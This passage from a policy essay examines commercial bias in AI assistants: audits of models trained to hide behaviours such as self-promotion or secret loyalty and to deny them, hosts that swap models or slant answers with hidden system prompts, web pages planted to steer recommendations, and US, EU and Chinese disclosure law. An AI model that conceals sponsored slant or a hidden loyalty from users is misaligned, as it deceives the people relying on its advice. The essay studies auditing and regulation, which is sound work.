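In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of hidden behaviours. They altered each model to show one of 14 behaviours, including self-promotion and secret loyalty to a country, and trained it not to admit this. An automated investigator that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts, even with ten guesses per attempt. With the best tool, it succeeded in 58.0%.

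That tool tested the model from the outside, using many varied prompts written by another model. Tools that examined a model's internal workings, which outsiders can do only with open weights, did worse. The investigator did reliably spot self-promotion, which showed up in ordinary answers. An audit would therefore probably find a crude commercial bias, but it might miss one that appears only when someone asks about vacuums.

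These tests may even overstate the auditors' ability, because the auditors knew there was something to find. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) reports that detectors of hidden intentions do well in controlled tests but perform far worse in more open settings, and that more capable models don't eliminate the difference.

### Whether openness protects users

Open weights still offer protections that ChatGPT's users don't have. People who run a model themselves can read and replace its system prompt, compare their copy with the original, and pass its answers through an ad filter of their choice. No host can swap the model or add ads. Someone who runs an unaltered copy offline needs to trust only the original developer.

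Even that trust could become less necessary. Most open-weight developers don't fully disclose their training data and methods, but *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small model whose whole training process is public. Anyone can rerun a single training step and check that the result exactly matches the published one. If enough people each check a few steps, they can verify the model together.

There seems to be no reliable count of how many people use any of these protections, but the practical obstacles are large. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to VESSL AI, an outside company that made a compressed copy called *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*. At four bits per parameter, the model takes up about 1.4 terabytes, nearly 90 times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. Willison notes that one enthusiast got the earlier Kimi K2.5 to run on a high-end Apple computer at about 1.7 tokens per second,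 or around four minutes for a 300-word answer. Smaller models run well at home, but someone who wants the strongest open model will normally use a host.

Developers rely on hosts too. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that Chinese laboratories with limited access to advanced chips can reach more users when outside companies run their models. Users of a hosted model lose most of the protections. They can't read the host's system prompt, and *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) warns that a model's name on a host's website doesn't prove that the host runs the original copy.

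*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial resellers that claim to give access to well-known models. Researchers had used 17 such services in 187 academic papers. A close audit of three found widespread differences from the official versions and signs that some were running other models. A reseller would usually do this to save money, but a host that can swap models unnoticed could also substitute one that favors a sponsor.

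*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found no reliable way for users to verify, with software alone, which model a determined host is running. An auditor with a reference copy can detect even small changes to the model if the host reveals the probabilities it gives to each possible next word, but many hosts don't. Secure hardware that certifies which model is running would provide stronger evidence, but hosts would have to install it. The certification would also have to cover the system prompt, since a host can slant an unaltered model's answers with one hidden sentence.

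Openness therefore helps most people only if experts check on their behalf. For NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the model and ran it on their own servers, which outsiders can't do with the models behind ChatGPT. They warned that hosted versions might give different results, so anyone who relies on a favourable audit when using a hosted copy is assuming that it behaves like the tested one.

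### Whose reputation is at stake

When a hosted copy of a model gives bad advice, users may blame the model's developer. Kimi's developer has experienced this with ordinary errors. It investigated complaints about poor benchmark scores and found that many came from incorrect settings, then found widespread differences between its own service and those of other hosts. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* warns that trust in open models will collapse if users can't tell a flaw in the model from a mistake by the host. If a host deliberately slanted the model's advice, the slant would be just as hard to trace to the host, which could call it a mistake if caught.

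A host has less incentive to be honest when users blame the model instead of the host. Suppose a user notices that an open model keeps recommending vacuum A, blames the model and switches to another on the same host. The host keeps the customer, so its λ in the bending condition is close to zero. The developer loses the user's trust even though it may have earned nothing from that copy, and it can't recall the model.

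Developers can respond by publishing test results for each host by name. Kimi's developer has published a set of tests for hosted copies of the model and plans to keep a public ranking of the results, which would give hosts a reputation to protect. A full check takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, so few ordinary users will run it. The tests cover mathematics, images and the use of tools, so a host could pass all of them even if its copy favoured a sponsor's products.

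## Who must disclose what under the law

A company with little reputation to lose may still have to answer to the law. Suppose someone asks an assistant for a vacuum cleaner and buys A, although B is cheaper and better. A's maker may have bought a labelled ad beside the answer, or paid the provider or the app's operator to have the model recommend A in its own words. It may also have planted a web page that steered the model without the provider's knowledge. These are the parties most likely to be responsible:

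| | Labelled ad | Paid recommendation in the model's own words | Steering by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The advertiser for its claims, the provider for a clear label | Whoever sold or ordered the recommendation, if nobody disclosed the payment | The seller; probably not the provider |
| European Union | The same | The same | The seller; the largest services must also assess and reduce the risk |
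| China | The same | Probably the provider, as publisher of the ad | The seller and the firm it hired |

Courts have had little chance to apply these rules to AI assistants, so much of the table is a prediction based on older law.

### Deception under American law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

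In a December 2015 policy, the FTC applied this test to ads formatted to look like other content, such as news articles. An ad that people are likely to mistake for independent content can be deceptive even if all its claims about the product are true. The same reasoning would cover an assistant that slants an answer to favor a sponsor without making a false statement.

Under the FTC's endorsement guides, last revised in 2023, someone who recommends a product must disclose a connection to its seller if the audience wouldn't expect the connection and it would affect how much weight people give the recommendation. The guides also cover endorsers that only appear to be people, so an assistant that called a vacuum "my pick" because of a commission would probably have to disclose it.

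The closest precedent may be the FTC's 2020 settlement with LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. The FTC alleged that LendEDU called its rankings objective while selling places in them, and the company agreed to pay $350,000. If OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers were false, the FTC could bring a similar case against it. A case against Meta would be harder because Meta has disclosed no rule on paid ranking in Meta AI. The FTC would have to show that Meta's silence misled people, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising its users less.

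Under its current priorities, the FTC is also most likely to target false promises. According to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, the agency still pursues companies for false statements about their AI products but has pulled back from cases about what the products can do. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr, whose software could write fake reviews. So if a booking site instructed a model to favour certain airlines and the model hid the sponsorship, the FTC would be more likely to pursue the site than the model's developer.

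Even a successful case may cost the company little. The FTC can order a company to stop deceiving people, but usually can't fine it for a first violation of Section 5. In 2021 the Supreme Court also made it harder for the FTC to recover consumers' money in court.

An outsider who steers an assistant can face stiffer penalties than the provider. Since October 2024, an FTC rule has banned fake reviews and allowed fines for companies that knowingly break it. It also bans companies from passing off a review site they control as independent. The rule applies to a vacuum maker that posts invented customer reviews for assistants to find. A hidden instruction to rank a product first is not a review, so the FTC would have to treat it as an ordinary deceptive practice and argue that it misled shoppers who never saw it.

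The provider in that case would probably owe the shopper nothing. The FTC has treated careless data security as an unfair practice, and it could try the same argument against a provider that ignored well-known ways of planting recommendations. The agency would have to show that the harm was substantial, that users couldn't reasonably avoid it and that no benefit outweighed it. Small losses to many people can count as substantial, so an $89 overpayment might be enough if it happened to many shoppers. But a provider could answer that nobody has found a complete defence against planted recommendations, and that the assistant is useful because it reads the open web.

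### Senator Markey's questions and bill

On January 22, 2026, six days after OpenAI announced its ads, Senator Edward Markey wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snap and xAI (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). He asked whether the companies have any commercial agreements that would influence how their models are trained or what the models recommend. He also asked what each company would tell users about such an agreement and how it would check that the disclosure works.

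Markey also asked OpenAI whether someone who talks to ChatGPT during a crisis might later get ads based on that conversation. A ban on ads in sensitive conversations doesn't prevent this. In his letters, he requested answers by February 12, but a senator acting alone can't compel them.

In March, Markey introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act. The amended text, U.S. Senate's *S.4199 Markey Substitute (as modified again)* (2026), would ban advertising to users whom a chatbot company knows, or should know from the circumstances, to be under 18. It would also ban recommendations to them if a financial connection between the company and the seller materially affects the recommendation's "weight or credibility". The endorsement guides use much the same test, but under the bill a company could not avoid the ban by disclosing the connection.

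The ban covers companies that build models and companies that offer chatbots to users, so it would apply to a booking site with a chatbot as well as to OpenAI. It would not cover planted web pages, because the people who plant them have no financial connection to the chatbot company. It also does not clearly cover a tool that adds its own affiliate links, because the commission goes to the tool's operator.

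Another part of the bill might limit outside steering by accident. A chatbot could use a minor's personal data only within the current session. By default, a session would end 12 hours after the minor's last message or three days after it began, whichever came first, though a parent could extend it to up to 30 days. If a note planted in the assistant's memory counted as personal data, it could not affect the assistant's answers to the minor after the session ended.

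The FTC could fine companies up to about $50,000 for each knowing violation of these rules. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the provider gained 55 cents by bending an answer. If each bent answer counted as a violation, imposing the maximum fine for one in 90,000 would remove that profit. Courts seldom impose the maximum, but much smaller fines could still remove the profit if regulators could find the violations.

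The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill unanimously on August 5, according to the Office of Senator Markey's *Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Committee Passage of His Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) notes that the committee had removed private individuals' right to sue, which leaves enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general. The committee vote is the latest step on record, and the bill will expire if Congress doesn't pass it by January 3, 2027. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that the House has already passed a competing package of child-safety bills, which several senators called "toothless".

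### State laws and investigations

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year, but few of the laws states have enacted deal directly with advertising. One exception is Utah's HB 452, which covers mental health chatbots. An earlier edition of the tracker (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists it as restricting both ads within chats and the sharing of chat logs for advertising. These chatbots may still show ads in Utah if they clearly identify each ad and disclose its sponsor.

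California's governor has signed SB 1119, which limits targeted advertising to children who use companion chatbots, according to the law firm FKKS's *California Legislation* (2026). Adults who ask a general assistant for shopping advice still depend mostly on their state's ordinary consumer protection laws.

State attorneys general enforce those laws, and a group of them is investigating OpenAI. Their June subpoena asks for documents on subjects including advertising, user retention and flattery by OpenAI's models, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026). Internal records could show whether advertising influences how OpenAI trains or designs ChatGPT, which outside tests can't. The FTC also opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies in September, but *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and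 other companies over potential AI risks* (CBS News, 2026) describes its subject as AI risks in general. Neither investigation is a finding that a company broke the law.

### European law

Article 26 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to show users, for each ad, that it is an ad, on whose behalf it appears, who paid for it and the main reasons it was chosen for them. Platforms also may not target ads through profiling that uses sensitive data, such as people's health or political opinions.

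Article 26, read literally, may not apply to ChatGPT's ads. It covers online platforms, which store information for their users and spread it to the public, as Facebook does. A private conversation with an assistant isn't spread to the public, and the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a different category. Article 26 does apply if Meta uses a conversation with Meta AI to choose an ad on Instagram, because Instagram is a platform.

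ChatGPT's designation also requires OpenAI to keep a public archive of its ads, assess the risks of its service and pay for an independent audit every year. These duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company, so around the end of December 2026. The archive would help an auditor compare advertisers with the products that ChatGPT recommends.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is the more useful law for a paid recommendation in the model's own words. It bans companies from showing search results without clearly disclosing ads or payments for a higher ranking, and authorities don't need to prove that anyone was misled. The directive defines ranking as the prominence a company gives to products, whatever technology it uses. That could well include the order of vacuums in an assistant's answer, although a court would have to decide whether a question to an assistant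 counts as a search. If it doesn't, the directive's general ban on hiding commercial intent could still apply.

The directive also prohibits sellers from posing as consumers or commissioning fake reviews, so it covers much of the outside steering described earlier. The Digital Services Act requires very large services, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to consider deliberate manipulation by outsiders and effects on consumer protection in their risk assessments. They must also take reasonable measures against the risks they find. These duties go further than American law, but they don't apply to smaller services or guarantee compensation to a shopper misled by a planted page.

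The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, but only if the technique causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Overpaying by $89 for a vacuum probably doesn't count as significant harm, but steering someone who can't pay the rent towards a payday loan might.

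On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) counts nearly twenty new obligations and notes that Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions. Until they agree on a text, the current directive remains in force.

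The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act covers AI agents that act on people's behalf, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it leaves too much of the work to users. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the act would protect people well when they use AI agents.

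### Chinese law

Since May 2023, China's market regulator has required whoever publishes an ad to label products with a paid ranking as "advertisement" and separate them clearly from natural search results. Reviews and personal recommendations that promote a product and include a way to buy it must carry the same label. The regulator wrote these rules with search engines and social media in mind, but they would probably also apply to an AI provider that took money to name a product first.

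The fine for publishing an ad that people can't recognize as an ad is at most 100,000 yuan (about $14,500). That is roughly three times the price of the most expensive package that CCTV found firms selling to get products into AI answers. False claims about a product carry higher fines.

In China, a Hangzhou court recently held two companies liable for supplying fake-review software, while in the United States the FTC dropped its order against another maker, Rytr. Holding suppliers liable is useful against outside manipulation because a company that openly sells software is easier to find than the thousands of accounts its customers use. But it could also punish toolmakers whose software has many honest uses.

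### Where responsibility gets lost

Pouryousef and colleagues point out that American and European disclosure rules assume users see an ad next to its label. Suppose a price-search tool correctly marks vacuum A as sponsored, but the model recommends A without mentioning the sponsorship. The tool's operator can say it disclosed the payment, and the model's provider can say it received no money and didn't know about the deal. A regulator could still argue that either of them misled the shopper, but neither fits the usual case of a company that took money and hid it.

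The law is clearer about planted pages, but the evidence is weaker. The seller is the obvious suspect, but benefiting from the page doesn't prove that it wrote it. An affiliate might have written it for the commission, or a marketing firm might have gone further than its client asked. J.C. Penney, for example, denied knowing about the links that had raised its ranking in Google's results. A seller in another country may also be out of the regulator's reach, and the page may be gone before anyone investigates.

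Shoppers can rarely bring a case because they would have to show what the assistant would have recommended without the steering, and their loss is often too small to justify hiring a lawyer. Rival sellers lose more and have more money to investigate, so they may be more effective plaintiffs.

### Labels, bans, loyalty and audits

Labels are the cheapest remedy and the one that existing law supports best. They let people discount a sponsor's claims and let advertisers reach customers without deceiving them. But the experiment with e-books suggests that labels protect shoppers only weakly when an assistant promotes a product in its own words. Labels also can't mark a better product that the assistant left out. Limits on the amount of advertising have the same weakness, because a provider can slant an answer without showing more ads.

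Bans for minors rest on the argument that children are the least able to recognize a sales pitch from something that talks like a friend. OpenAI already excludes users it believes to be under 18, so Markey's ban would change little for the company now, but would prevent it from reversing that policy. The main objection is that companies would have to find out who is under 18. Daly (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *The Youth AI Privacy Act’s Privacy Paradox*, argues that this leads companies to collect more data about everyone. The group would rather give all users the same protections. Public Knowledge, another digital rights group, supports the bill partly because it doesn't require age checks, according to SAN's *The privacy paradox*. The two groups disagree mainly about what companies would do to avoid liability.

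Banning ads in conversations about sensitive topics protects people when they are most vulnerable, and writing the ban into law would prevent providers from relaxing it when they need revenue. But conversations don't divide neatly into topics, and a ban that covers only the sensitive conversation still allows ads based on it the next day. Restricting how companies use data from these conversations would close that gap better than restricting where ads appear.

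A duty of loyalty would require the assistant's provider to put the user's interests ahead of its own, much as a lawyer must with a client. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed such duties for online companies that hold personal data. Applied to assistants, the duty would cover framing, omissions and follow-up questions, because it concerns the reason for the advice, not its form. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, the duty would raise the adviser's expected cost of recommending the wrong product. If that cost rose to $50, a $5 commission from A's maker would lower the threshold for recommending A only from 50% to 45%.

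Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's idea in 2019, arguing that companies can't be loyal to users while their business depends on exploiting them and their directors answer to shareholders. With assistants, "best for the user" is also often a matter of opinion, and courts would struggle to review millions of recommendations. A shop's own assistant also has a legitimate reason to promote the shop's goods. A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems by forbidding any assistant that presents itself as independent from letting a payment change its organic answers. Markey's bill already contains nearly this rule for minors, and legislators could extend it to adults without having to check anyone's age.

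Outside audits are the best way to check whether a provider follows such a rule, since users can't check for themselves. A law could require providers to let auditors repeat the same questions with commercial influences switched off, and see records of how the provider chooses between versions of a model. But audits cost money, and a provider that pays its own auditor may get a lenient one. The EU's annual audits check whether a company meets its legal duties, so they will test for slanted answers only if the auditors treat slanting as one of the risks the company must reduce.

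Most of these remedies do little about manipulation by outsiders. A planted page carries no label, and a provider that doesn't know about the page hasn't been disloyal in the usual sense. Legislators could also require providers to take reasonable care against known methods of manipulation. Auditors could test this by planting invented products in copies of web pages, as Luo and Chen did. Providers might protect themselves by recommending only famous brands, so auditors would also have to measure how often the assistant recommends good products from little-known companies.
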